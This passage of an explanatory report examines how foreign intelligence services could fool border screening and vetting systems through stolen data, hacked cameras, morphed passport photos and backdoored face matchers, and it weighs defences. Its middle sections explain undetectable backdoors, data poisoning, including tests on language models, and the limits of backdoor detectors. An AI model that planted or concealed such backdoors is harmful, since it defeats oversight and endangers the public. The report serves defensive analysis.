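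Badgi (2026) warns that an agency creates an "aggregation hazard" when it combines such collections. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, uses ImmigrationOS, a system built by the software company Palantir, to search licence plates, utility records, biometric scans and other data together. Records of an intelligence officer's address, car and face are each of modest value, but together they could show a foreign service where she lives, whom she meets and when she leaves home. The collection covers soldiers' families, federal contractors and intelligence staff along with everyone else, and they cannot replace their biometric data if it is stolen.

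Badgi's warning is an argument about incentives. She does not claim that anyone has broken into ImmigrationOS, and her evidence that someone could is indirect but fairly specific. DHS was more than a year late on 266 plans to fix security problems in its most valuable systems. ICE also buys data from private brokers, which no federal cybersecurity standard covers. One of its suppliers, LexisNexis, confirmed in May 2025 that attackers had obtained data on more than 364,000 people through an outside software development platform.

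### Reading a record and changing it

All of these thieves copied data or could have. An intelligence officer whose old photograph is on file under another name would benefit more from having the photograph deleted or replaced. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a foreign service altering a watchlist entry, a stored biometric or a vetting file. The closest are the unconfirmed claims, described earlier, about allied passport controls and the British visa network.

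Changing a record is harder than copying it. A thief needs to read the data only once, and the copy is still useful years later. Someone changing a record needs write access to the database and has to know which record to change, which may require stealing data first. The change also has to survive backups and updates from other agencies until the intelligence officer has crossed the border.

Administrator accounts can remove the first of these obstacles. A second TSA audit, from late September 2026, found that the agency had given some of these accounts permissions nobody had authorised. ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026) reports that auditors looked at 362 of the 6,179 employees who left in fiscal 2024 and found that TSA did not consistently disable their accounts within three days. For people dismissed for cause, TSA took longer on average than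 the 30-minute limit. FedScoop's *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* reports that an earlier audit found similar neglect at CBP. Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* notes that neither TSA audit shows that anybody exploited these weaknesses, or that the badly managed accounts could reach the face-matching machines.

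Israel's National Cyber Directorate said that groups connected to Iran had broken into at least 60 Israeli companies and organisations and wiped their data, according to Express News' *Iranian-Linked Groups Hacked Into at Least 50 Security Cameras in Israel*. Such groups can therefore gain enough access to delete data, but victims notice a wiped database at once. Removing one man from a watchlist of 10,000 would take similar access, but the hackers would have to leave every other record intact.

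### Cameras turned against their owners

The best recent evidence that states exploit each other's surveillance systems comes from Tehran's traffic cameras. On 28 February 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his office in the city. Nairametrics' *Israel hacked Iran’s traffic cameras to trace Khamenei* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Israel had been able to access the cameras for years. Israeli intelligence sources told the newspaper that nearly all of them were compromised and sent encrypted footage to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked. Israeli analysts used algorithms to build files on the guards, with their addresses, working hours, routes and the people they protected.

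Those sources had reasons to advertise their success, but Iranian officials had already admitted part of what they described. Investor.bg's *Хакнати пътни камери са позволили наблюдение и локализация на Али Хаменей* reports that in autumn 2025 a Tehran city councillor, Mehdi Abbasi, confirmed that Israel had used images from the network. A member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, claimed that Israel controlled every camera at the city's junctions. These admissions from the Iranian side make the break-in credible. It is less certain how much the break-in contributed to the killing, because the CIA also had another source and Israel had recruited people on the ground.

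The Iranian state is thought to use the same cameras to identify protesters and opponents. It had therefore built a system that could follow people around the capital, and Israel used it for the same purpose. Access to such a system is much more valuable to an intruder who has software to analyse the footage. A thousand cameras record 24,000 hours of video a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. However, none of these accounts establishes that Israel used Iran's own face-matching software, and following guards by their cars and parking places may not require any.

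Iran has done the same to Israel, apparently on a smaller scale. In December 2025, Yossi Karadi, head of the Israeli cyber directorate, disclosed that Iran had broken into road and parking cameras during the June 2025 war to track prominent Israelis for possible attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. Iranian operatives also got into a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a missile hit the institute.

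It is unclear how many cameras were broken into. Express News reports that Iranian-linked groups broke into at least 50 after the 2026 war began, while The Jerusalem Post reports that Karadi said in March that his directorate had blocked 50 attempts. One outlet may have misunderstood the figure, or the two may be counting different things. NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) gives a total of more than 250 cameras between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites.

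Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Attacks on Surveillance Cameras Linked to Iranian Hackers* reports that Check Point, an Israeli security company, traced attempts to break into cameras in Israel, four Gulf states and Cyprus to infrastructure it links to Iran. The attempts rose sharply on the day of the first strikes. They used known flaws that the manufacturers had already issued fixes for, so the attackers did not need a new technique to break into cameras whose owners had not updated them.

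Many of these cameras belonged to households and businesses, and none of the reports describes a break-in to a border system or a watchlist. The intruders mostly watched, but in one case they also changed a camera's menu language, perhaps by accident. A poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that the camera above his chicken coop had switched to Arabic and called the cyber directorate, which found that hackers had broken into the camera. He would have had no reason to call if the language had not changed. The camera had a view of Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border, so it could have given the hackers military intelligence.

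Fear of such a break-in can also lead security services to stop using their own system. After Khamenei's death, the Russian security services switched off a camera system meant to protect the country's leaders, according to NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026), a summary of another Financial Times report. The shutdown is evidence that the Russians feared a break-in, but it does not establish that one had happened.

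## Why is manipulation hard to detect when the system gives no reasons?

The poultry farmer discovered the break-in because his camera's menu had changed language. Officials who run a screening system rarely get such a clue. When a hostile intelligence service has deceived the software, the officer sees a match, a low risk score or an empty list of alerts, just as he would for an honest traveller.

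The agency's own statistics won't reveal the error either. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious tax returns. The vendor has secretly built in a list of favoured people, whose returns the model marks as honest. Human auditors read only the returns that the model flags, so they never see the protected ones. Watchlist searches have the same problem. Reviewers can count how many alarms were false, but they don't examine the travellers who raised no alarm. To count the misses, the agency would have to know who those travellers really were, and it relies on the system to identify them.

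Complaints don't make up for the missing reasons. A traveller whom the system wrongly stops may write to a newspaper or sue, but one whom it wrongly lets through keeps quiet, so almost all the errors an agency hears about are false alarms. A loyal official framed by a hostile service would complain, but her complaint would sound like those of the many people flagged by accident, and without reasons she couldn't point to the false entry that got her flagged.

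Even when someone discovers a missed match caused by tampering, it looks like the many caused by poor lighting or an old photograph.

Sometimes the evidence investigators need has been deleted. CBP keeps photographs of US citizens for no more than 12 hours, which protects privacy and leaves less for a thief to copy. But suppose an intelligence officer flies in on an American passport with a morphed photo, and a better morph detector comes out a year later. Investigators can test the morph, which the passport office still holds, but they can't compare it with the officer's face because CBP has deleted the picture taken on arrival. If he had used a foreign passport, that picture could still be on file.

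### How much does a missed match reveal?

Repeated misses of the same person should be more suspicious than a single one. Suppose a search misses 5% of watchlisted people for ordinary reasons. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody has tampered with the system to protect a particular person, and that such tampering always works. If *p* is that starting chance and *m* is the ordinary miss rate, the chance of tampering after *n* independent misses is

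*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*^*n*]

The middle column of the table gives the results. The right-hand column drops the assumption of independence, in a way explained below.

| Misses of the same person | Chance of tampering, if misses are independent | Chance of tampering, if the software always misses some people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.25% |

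Three misses are not conclusive evidence of tampering. If tampering protects an average of one person on a watchlist of 10,000, and everyone on the list crosses three times, the software will also miss about 1.25 people all three times by accident. Someone missed three times is therefore protected by tampering slightly less than half the time. This result depends heavily on the initial chance that a given person is protected, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in a million, even four independent misses would raise it only to about 14%.

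Repeated misses of the same person are seldom independent, because the same causes recur. The agency may have only a blurred photograph of him, or he may always cross at the same badly lit kiosk. Suppose the 5% average miss rate combines two groups. The software misses 4% of people every time because their stored photographs are poor, and misses the other 96% only about 1% of the time. Then a second miss adds very little to the suspicion and later ones add almost nothing, since a bad photograph would cause them just as reliably as tampering would. An investigator would learn more by looking at the stored photograph, because the innocent explanation is weaker if it is sharp and recent.

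Investigators also seldom learn of a miss, because they find out only when something else identifies the traveller, such as a fingerprint, an informant or an arrest. They could then review his earlier crossings and count the misses, but only if the photographs still exist and they know which names he used.

### What does an explanation of a face match show?

An agency could ask for software that explains its results. For face matching, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the parts of the face that contributed most to the score. One way to make such a map is to hide a small part of the picture, rerun the matcher, note how far the score falls, and repeat across the whole face.

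*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that one method, xFace, runs the network 2,260 times to produce a single map. That is practical for one disputed match. But when a search misses someone on a list of 10,000, it has made 10,000 comparisons, all below the threshold. Mapping every one would take about 23 million runs, and an analyst would not know which map to look at.

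A map is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it picks out all the regions that substantially influence the model's output and no others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes problems with earlier methods. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that some maps can look much the same after somebody scrambles the model's weights, which means those maps can't show what the model learned. Hooker and colleagues found that several methods ranked parts of a picture little better than chance, and other researchers changed maps by altering pictures in ways that people can't see.

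*FAME* (2026) presents maps for pairs of photographs of the same person, meant to show which parts of the face each of three face recognition networks of different sizes relied on. Looking at a map isn't enough to tell whether it is accurate, because a map centred on the eyes looks sensible whether or not the network relied on them.

Researchers therefore test maps by experiment. In a deletion test, they hide the map's highest-ranked regions one by one and measure how quickly the similarity score falls. In an insertion test, they start with a hidden face and reveal those regions first. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, a matcher that works from small patches of the face got the best results, and xFace came second. The eyes and nose usually mattered most, and hiding them sharply lowered impostors' scores.

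These results suggest that the maps reflect something real about the matcher, but it is harder to say how much, because a partly covered face is also an unusual picture. Even a plain grey rectangle on the forehead could disrupt FaceNet. A falling score may therefore mean that the picture is unlike anything in the training data, not that the network relied on the hidden part. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the results also depend on the size of the hidden pieces and what replaces them.

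Developers have begun using language models to write explanations of face matches. In *Found in Translation* (2025), three small language models received the similarity score and a table of how much each part of the face had contributed to it, and turned them into text for a general reader. The text can't describe the decision more accurately than the table does. *VerLM* (2026) presents a single model that compares two pictures, decides whether they show the same person and writes an explanation. Its developers trained it on descriptions of facial differences that a language model had written and people had checked, which teaches it to write descriptions that people accept. A sentence about the shape of the noses may be accurate and still have nothing to do with the decision, and an officer reading it couldn't tell.

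Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not expose most of the deceptions described so far. When Vogel returns with a genuine passport in Lund's name, the software correctly finds that his face matches the photograph. A map of the facial areas that most affected the score would probably highlight the eyes and nose for a morph, as it does for a genuine match. If someone has deleted a conviction from a police database, the vetting software can accurately report that it found none. Explanations should help most against a backdoor with a visible trigger, because an officer who sees that the score came mainly from a traveller's glasses has good reason to look again.

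### Can anyone prove that a model has no backdoor?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing cannot always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company can add a hidden check for a digital signature, like the one on a passport chip. For a fee, it tells a customer how to make tiny changes to the requested sum so that the application carries a valid signature and the model approves the loan. The bank could test the model for years without finding an application on which it differs from a model without the backdoor, because finding one would require forging a signature. Further training would not reliably remove this kind of backdoor.

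That proof concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. An engineer who examined the model might notice the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers used in training. Even someone with all the weights and training data could not efficiently tell the result from a model without a backdoor, unless certain mathematical problems are easier than cryptographers believe. But this second proof covers only simple kinds of model, including networks with one hidden layer, and modern face matchers have many hidden layers.

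The signature method also works better with uploaded files than with faces captured by a camera. Someone who uploads a form or a photograph controls every digit of the file, while a traveller at a gate can't control the exact value of each pixel the camera records. Printing and scanning a photograph would scramble a signature hidden in it. In theory, this makes remote enrolment and automated vetting more exposed to this kind of backdoor than a staffed border.

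A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

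in three steps, one for each bracket and one for the final sum. The random number cancels out. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user almost never asks that question directly. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

This defence works only when the answers to random questions can be combined into the answer to the real one. The proofs cover tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial or one of certain simpler rules, such as a shallow decision tree. A risk score based on a handful of facts might qualify, but there appears to be no such proof for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A cruder defence is to test slightly altered copies of a picture and take the majority answer,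 but this fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers for all similar pictures. The backdoor that Zehavi and colleagues built to hide one man affects nearly all of his photographs, so small alterations would probably not defeat it.

The October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attacker's model has to learn from those examples which inputs carry the trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model the same way and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too complicated for that defender to reconstruct.

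Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16. With the largest training set, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, neither side's models did better than guessing.

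The preprint's proof excludes attackers who change the weights directly, as Zehavi and colleagues did. Its experiments tested only language models, although Kaneko argues that the theory applies to other networks. For a border agency, the main obstacle would be getting labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko expects defenders to collect them by attacking their own models or by investigating incidents, but an agency that has never noticed an incident cannot use the second method.

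### How well do backdoor detectors work?

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection.

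Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works less well on large models because a backdoor leaves proportionally fainter traces in them. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers, searching for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong result. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, though it takes much more computing power.

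The programme scored detectors with the same kind of index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector in one object detection round scored 0.926. In a round on software that recognises malicious PDF files, one detector scored up to 0.99 by measuring how much each part of the input influenced the model. Four teams scored 1 in a round on large language models.

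Those perfect scores were for backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The same four detectors gave widely varying results on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. In earlier tests on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to the results. An unreliable backdoor would be too risky for an intelligence officer going through passport control, but it could still be useful against street cameras, or to a service that sends several applicants and needs only one to get through.

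Detectors also raised false alarms about models that nobody had tampered with. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut much as he would a planted trigger. A detector may therefore flag the model. Such an alarm is a useful warning of a weakness but poor evidence of sabotage.

TrojAI's results are only an indirect guide to face matching. The rounds that Reese and colleagues list covered tasks such as recognising street signs, analysing text and spotting malicious network traffic, and a detector that worked on one kind of task often failed on another. Many detectors' performance also depended on details of how the developer had trained the model. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the rest of the model remains an unsolved problem.

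Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tested a way to detect backdoors in face recognition. They planted backdoors triggered by sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks or fake moustaches in various colours. Their software first estimated the pattern that activated the backdoor, then searched a collection of similar accessories for the closest match. In the table below, "brute force" means pasting each accessory onto faces at many positions and sizes.

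| Test | Trigger among the top five guesses, new method | Trigger among the top five guesses, brute force |
|---|---|---|
| One accessory, from a collection of 50 | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, with 101 unrelated objects added to the collection | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories worn together | 20% | 0% |

An investigator may not need to identify the exact accessory. Even for pairs of accessories, the triggers the software proposed activated the backdoor in 89% of pictures on average, which would be enough to show that something was wrong with the model.

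Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. In a test on ten clean and ten tampered networks, the software caught nearly all the tampered ones at one setting but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one in 100 models that an agency buys has a backdoor, a model flagged at that setting would have only about a 2% chance of having one. Raj and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms revealed accidental weaknesses, as in TrojAI. Their networks also sorted faces into a fixed list of people, which a border matcher does not do. A search for accessories would not find a backdoor that responds to a particular man's face.

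Another approach checks the pictures instead of the model. In *From Detection to Correction*, five models that process both images and text vote on whether a face picture contains a trigger, and the software adds noise to neutralise it. The paper claims 100% accuracy on three standard collections. It is unclear how well this would work in an airport queue, where many honest travellers wear the make-up, hats and glasses that can serve as triggers. A false alarm should at least cause less delay, because the software corrects a suspicious picture and lets the check continue.

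### Do officers catch what the software misses?

Agencies rely on officers to correct the software's mistakes, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them, makes this less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag, and also follow its wrong advice. At a border, an officer could overlook someone on a watchlist because the search missed them, or accept an impostor because the software reported a match. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the design of the screen and how accountable people are, so measurements from aircraft cockpits would not apply directly to passport desks.

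Better software may make people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Border officers get little practice at finding impostors. At CBP's rate of a little over two impostors per million travellers, an officer who sees 500 travellers a day and works 200 days a year would meet one about every four years. The rest of the time, trusting the match is nearly always right.

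*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that reviewers' ability to spot false matches depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. This may be because a stricter threshold removes the obvious errors and leaves false matches between people who look very alike. If so, an agency can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors after it tightens the threshold. People also accept many morphed photos even when no software influences them.

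### Would explanations help attackers?

Officials have a good argument for keeping reasons secret, because an explanation that helps an honest applicant also helps a hostile service. If a refusal letter listed the facts that raised an agent's risk score, his service would know which ones to change. An online identity check that returned a saliency map with every refusal might show an attacker where to put a patch and let him design it with fewer queries.

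The argument against giving reasons is much stronger for applicants than for investigators. An agency can record which rules or records led to a decision, as ATS does for cargo, without showing them to the applicant. Someone recruited by a foreign service inside the agency could still leak the reasons, but they could also leak the rules and watchlists. Without the reasons, the agency's analysts are less likely to notice that a score depended on a false entry or a pair of glasses worn to fool the system.

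Secrecy also gives limited protection against a patient attacker. The group in *Carnival Booth* could evade a profile without learning what was in it, and researchers found the Secure 1000's blind spots after buying one. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key. The principle fits screening imperfectly, because an agency can replace a leaked key in minutes but may have no equally good replacement for leaked vetting rules. This is a reason to keep some rules secret, as long as the agency doesn't depend on their staying secret.

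Human judgement is opaque too. An officer who lets a traveller through may not know exactly why the face looked right, and the reason he gives later may not be the real one, so it would be unfair to demand a complete explanation only from software. But officers differ in the mistakes they make, while every gate with the same model and settings has the same weaknesses. An intelligence service that finds one can use it at many gates until somebody changes the software.

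One advantage of software over an officer is that investigators can repeat its decisions. If an agency has kept both photographs, the threshold and a copy of the model, it can rerun the comparison years later and check the result with another vendor's matcher.

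## Which defences work, and who must apply them?

Rerunning an old comparison helps only after somebody has begun to suspect a traveller. To stop a deception beforehand, an agency has to choose a defence that fits the attack. Taking passport photographs under official control keeps out morphs, for example, but does not stop an intelligence officer whose government has issued him a genuine passport in a false name. Hardly any of these defences has a published success rate from real use, so most are supported mainly by reasoning about how the attacks work.

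### Taking the photograph under official control

In trusted capture, the passport office controls how the photograph is taken. The applicant never handles the picture, so he can't alter it or blend it with another face to make a morph, however good his software is. Ngan and Grother count keeping morphs out of the system among the most effective defences.

They place most trust in live capture in front of an attendant. To spare applicants a long journey, a passport office can authorise photographers at town halls or post offices, provided it trains and vets them and they send the pictures directly to the office. An unattended photo booth deserves less trust, and it has to protect the picture cryptographically so that nobody can swap it. It also needs presentation attack detection to stop an applicant from holding up a tablet showing a morph. A secure phone app needs defences against injected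 video as well.

Nobody appears to have published a count of morphs before and after a country adopted trusted capture. Trusted capture also does not prevent an older trick, in which an accomplice who looks enough like the officer sits for an unaltered photograph and lends him the passport.

### Germany's new rules and its old passports

Germany passed a law in 2020 to stop people attaching several identities to one passport, as Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* describes. The new rules on photographs took effect on 1 May 2025. According to BSI, the country's Federal Office for Information Security, applicants can now have their photograph taken either by the passport office or by a photographer who sends it to the office through a secure channel.

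For the office route, the federal government gives municipalities free capture stations called PointID, made by the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei. Applicants pay a €6 fee, according to heise online's *Digital photos only*. The stations include presentation attack detection for faces and fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. For the photographer's route, according to a German presentation published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the photographer proves his identity with an electronic ID, uploads the encrypted picture to a cloud service and gives the customer a printed code. The passport office uses the code to retrieve the picture.

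Terminals in Berlin were not working in the first week of the rollout, and some people still had to bring printed photographs, according to social media posts cited in Biometric Update's *Germany rolls out biometric kiosks to streamline digital ID issuance*. The presentation describes the cloud as certified, but heise online's *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* reports that in June 2025 no transfer service on the market had yet completed official certification.

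Having photographers submit the pictures also leaves a lasting weakness, because encryption and an electronic ID prove who sent a picture but not that it shows only one face. A bribed photographer could upload a morph, although the upload would identify him. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* argues that morphing remains a major challenge despite the new rules. The institute has an interest in saying so because it develops software to detect manipulated photographs, but the risk of bribery shows that the point is sound.

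The risk will last much longer because of old passports. Germany's adult passports last ten years, so a morphed one issued in April 2025 will be valid until April 2035. If Germans renew these passports at an even rate, about 86% of those in use in October 2026 date from before the change. Ngan and Grother suggest that airport gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with live, attended enrolment, which would reduce false alarms. For German passports, a gate would also have to check the date of issue and how the photograph was supplied. An intelligence service can instead look for an accomplice in a country that still accepts pictures from applicants.

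### One suspected morph, from the alarm to a fresh photograph

Suppose an accomplice applies online to renew his passport and submits a photo that morphs his face with an intelligence officer's. The passport office's single-image detector flags the photo. Ngan and Grother's guide sets out what an investigator should do next.

She looks for visible traces of blending, then reads the data attached to the image file, which may record the date, the place, the camera and the editing software. A careless applicant might leave the name of a morphing program there, but a professional intelligence service would probably remove it.

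Because this is a renewal, the office may hold earlier photographs of the accomplice. The investigator compares each of them with the new picture, using a live-comparison detector, a face matcher and her own eyes. She also searches the whole collection for matches to the new picture. The accomplice's old photographs should come up with very high scores if the new picture is genuine, and with high but lower than usual scores if it is a morph. A morph may also bring up the intelligence officer's photograph if he has ever held a passport from that country.

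The office then rejects the application, keeps the papers and the picture as evidence, and asks for a new photograph taken through trusted capture. This keeps a morph out of the passport even if nobody proves that the first picture was one. An honest applicant is only inconvenienced for an afternoon, so a passport office can reasonably act on fairly weak evidence.

A border officer has a harder decision, because the passport already exists and the traveller is standing in front of him. When a live-comparison detector raises the alarm, the guide advises sending the traveller to a second inspection. Staff there look for a scar, a mole or an ear shape that appears in only one of the pictures. They take a fresh, high-quality photograph and run the detector again on both live pictures, since their software may be a different version from the one at the gate. They then compare three images with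 a face matcher. If *M* is the passport photograph, *X* the picture from the gate and *Y* the fresh one, the scores should rise in this order:

*s*(*M*, *X*) < *s*(*M*, *Y*) < *s*(*X*, *Y*)

The fresh picture is better than the one from the gate, and the two live pictures show the same man on the same day. A morph can produce the same order of scores, so the investigator has to check how high the middle one is. In an invented example, the passport photograph scores 0.75 against the gate picture and 0.88 against the fresh one, and the two live pictures score 0.97 against each other. The traveller is probably honest, and the gate had bad light. With the accomplice from the earlier example, who looks somewhat like the traveller, a morph would give about 0.61, 0.71 and 0.97. The middle score is still low despite the better light, which suggests the problem is the passport photograph.

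Ageing is quite a plausible explanation for a score of 0.71 if that passport is nine years old, but a poor one if it is two years old. Ngan and Grother stress that investigators need to know the normal range of scores for their own matcher, cameras and travellers, and that they learn it best from experience with the system in use.

### A second biometric and a search of old records

Fingerprints can resolve an uncertain face match. Some countries store fingerprints or iris images on the passport chip, and they often collect these in person, which makes manipulation much less likely. An intelligence officer carrying the accomplice's passport might match the morphed photo but not the accomplice's fingerprints. Biometric Update reports that Ngan named Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of a combined check that could work against morphs. The same check would also protect against a backdoor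 in the face matcher, unless the attacker has tampered with the fingerprint software too.

Fingerprint checks slow the lanes and create another collection of data that nobody can replace after a theft. A foreign border agency may also be unable to use the fingerprints in European passports, because the chip releases them only to a reader with a certificate that the issuing country has authorised.

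The fingerprints on the passport chip won't expose Vogel when he returns as Lund, because his own government put them there. Only a search against earlier records can connect the two names, so this search is the most important defence against a state.

At the false positive rate of 0.3% used earlier, a face search of this kind would wrongly link about ten passengers a day to somebody else's record in a lane that handles 3,500. If the old records include fingerprints, staff can dismiss most of these false links quickly, so the two defences work better together. The search can't find a first-time visitor or a record that an insider has deleted.

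### Two matchers, and officers who check at random

An agency could buy face matchers from two companies and run both. The passport gate would open only if both found a match, while a watchlist search would raise an alarm if either did. An intelligence service would then have to plant a backdoor in both products to get an undercover officer through.

Using two matchers is much weaker against morphs, because a morph resembles both of the people blended into it, whichever software compares the faces. On one set of faces, nearly all of Di Domenico and colleagues' morphs fooled three commercial matchers at once. Two matchers also reject more honest travellers. If each wrongly rejects 0.14% of them, the pair will wrongly reject up to 0.28%. The two products have to be independent, and they may not be if their vendors started from the same public model or licensed the same component.

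An agency could run the second matcher overnight instead of at the gate, rechecking travellers whose earlier photographs are on file. Staff could then review the cases in which only one product found the old record. With a miss rate of 0.13%, a million such travellers would produce up to 1,300 cases that the first product missed. Most would have innocent causes, but staff could start with those where both photographs are sharp. No published trial of two independent matchers at a border appears to exist, so these benefits are an inference from how backdoors work.

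Random referral means sending some travellers to an officer even though the software has cleared them. It makes trial runs like those described in *Carnival Booth* less reliable, and it makes frequent crossings riskier for an intelligence officer. If staff refer 2% of travellers at random, someone who crosses ten times has an 18% chance of at least one referral. At a lane with 3,500 passengers a day, staff would conduct 70 extra interviews daily.

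But a referral will add little if the officer merely looks at the photograph again, because people accept most morphs. Staff should take fingerprints or use a different matcher. Random referral is also a poor way to count impostors. CBP has caught a little over two impostors per million travellers. If those it misses are equally rare, checking 2% of travellers would find about one more for every 25 million people who cross. Random referral is better at revealing common failures, such as a badly placed camera.

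### Protecting the model file and the records

A vendor can protect a finished model with a digital signature. The vendor calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight in the file, and signs it with a secret key. The agency's computers will not load a file whose signature does not match. This stops an integrator, an administrator or a thief in the delivery chain from swapping the model. An agency could also compare the hash with the hash of the copy NIST tested, which would at least confirm that NIST's score applies to the product it installed.

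A signature does not protect against an employee of the vendor who alters the model before signing. Reproducible training would make that harder. A separate team trains the model again from the same data, code and settings, and checks whether the result is identical. If someone has edited the weights by hand, the two files will differ. The vendor has to record every random choice made during training, pay for the training twice and show outsiders its trade secrets. Even then, poisoned data will produce the same backdoor both times. Because backdoor detectors are limited, it still makes sense to block the easier attacks, such as editing the weights by hand. There appears to be no published account of a border agency requiring reproducible training.

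To defend against altered records, an agency needs a protected audit log of who viewed or changed each watchlist entry, vetting record and threshold, stored where administrators of the main system can't edit it. If each line of the log includes a hash of the line before, deleting a line from the middle leaves a mismatch that a check can detect. The log doesn't prevent a bribed clerk from removing a watchlist entry, but investigators can use it to identify him.

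With an access log, TSA could also have seen when a vendor copied identity images from its checkpoint machines. According to Biometric Update, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, had called in 2025 for such logs and for audits.

### Do agencies test for hostile manipulation?

An agency can test its whole system by putting volunteers on the watchlist and sending them through the airport, or by having a colleague apply with a morphed photo, without warning the staff on duty. These tests can reveal a wrong threshold, a detector that someone has switched off or an officer who waves everyone through.

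The planted people need to be fairly numerous. If the software finds all of 60, its true miss rate could still be about 5%, and if it finds all of 300, about 1%. No number of volunteers will expose a backdoor that protects one particular spy. Planted records can also serve as tripwires, since only an intruder or a curious insider has reason to open the file of a person who doesn't exist.

Most published testing measures accuracy and bias. Petersen (2025), in *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*, reports that DHS's face recognition and capture systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. DHS tested eight uses of the technology and found differences between volunteers with lighter and darker skin, according to MeriTalk. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition audit shows U.S. Customs has some privacy and notification work* describes a 2020 audit that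 told CBP to set up alerts for when face matching of departing passengers falls below its targets. Such an alert would catch sabotage that affects all passengers, but it would miss a change that hides a single person.

NIST's morph evaluation and DHS's two liveness trials provide some evidence of hostile testing, but they tested products rather than a working border. The inspector general's September 2026 audit of TSA came closer to testing a working border, because it included covert tests at airport checkpoints with fraudulent identification. The tests led to three findings and six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected. The details are classified or otherwise unavailable, so the public can't tell how many testers got through or whether any of them tried to deceive the face matcher.

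Covert tests need to surprise the staff being tested. According to Defense Daily, a 2009 inspector general's report found that a message to TSA staff had given away covert tests. The message described a couple to expect, including a white woman whose ID had a picture of an Asian woman. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that it had gone out.

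No agency appears to have published a test that checks a working border or vetting system for poisoned data, backdoors or altered records, though agencies may have run such tests in secret.

### Longer retention, stricter thresholds and more secrecy

PCLOB's staff called TSA's ordinary face check a "nearly ideal case of data protection", because the machine holds the images for only a few seconds. But if an investigator later suspects one of those passengers, the images will probably be gone. By contrast, DHS may keep photographs of non-citizens for 75 years, which allows a search to connect Lund with Vogel.

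Few intelligence officers work for more than 40 years, however, so keeping pictures for the last decades of that period adds little to the defence and leaves more for a thief to steal. An agency could choose a limit close to the length of a career. For people whose pictures it now deletes within hours, it could keep only a small random sample and the pictures that raised an alarm, in a separate store that few people can access. People who have done nothing wrong would still lose some privacy, and the store would still be worth stealing.

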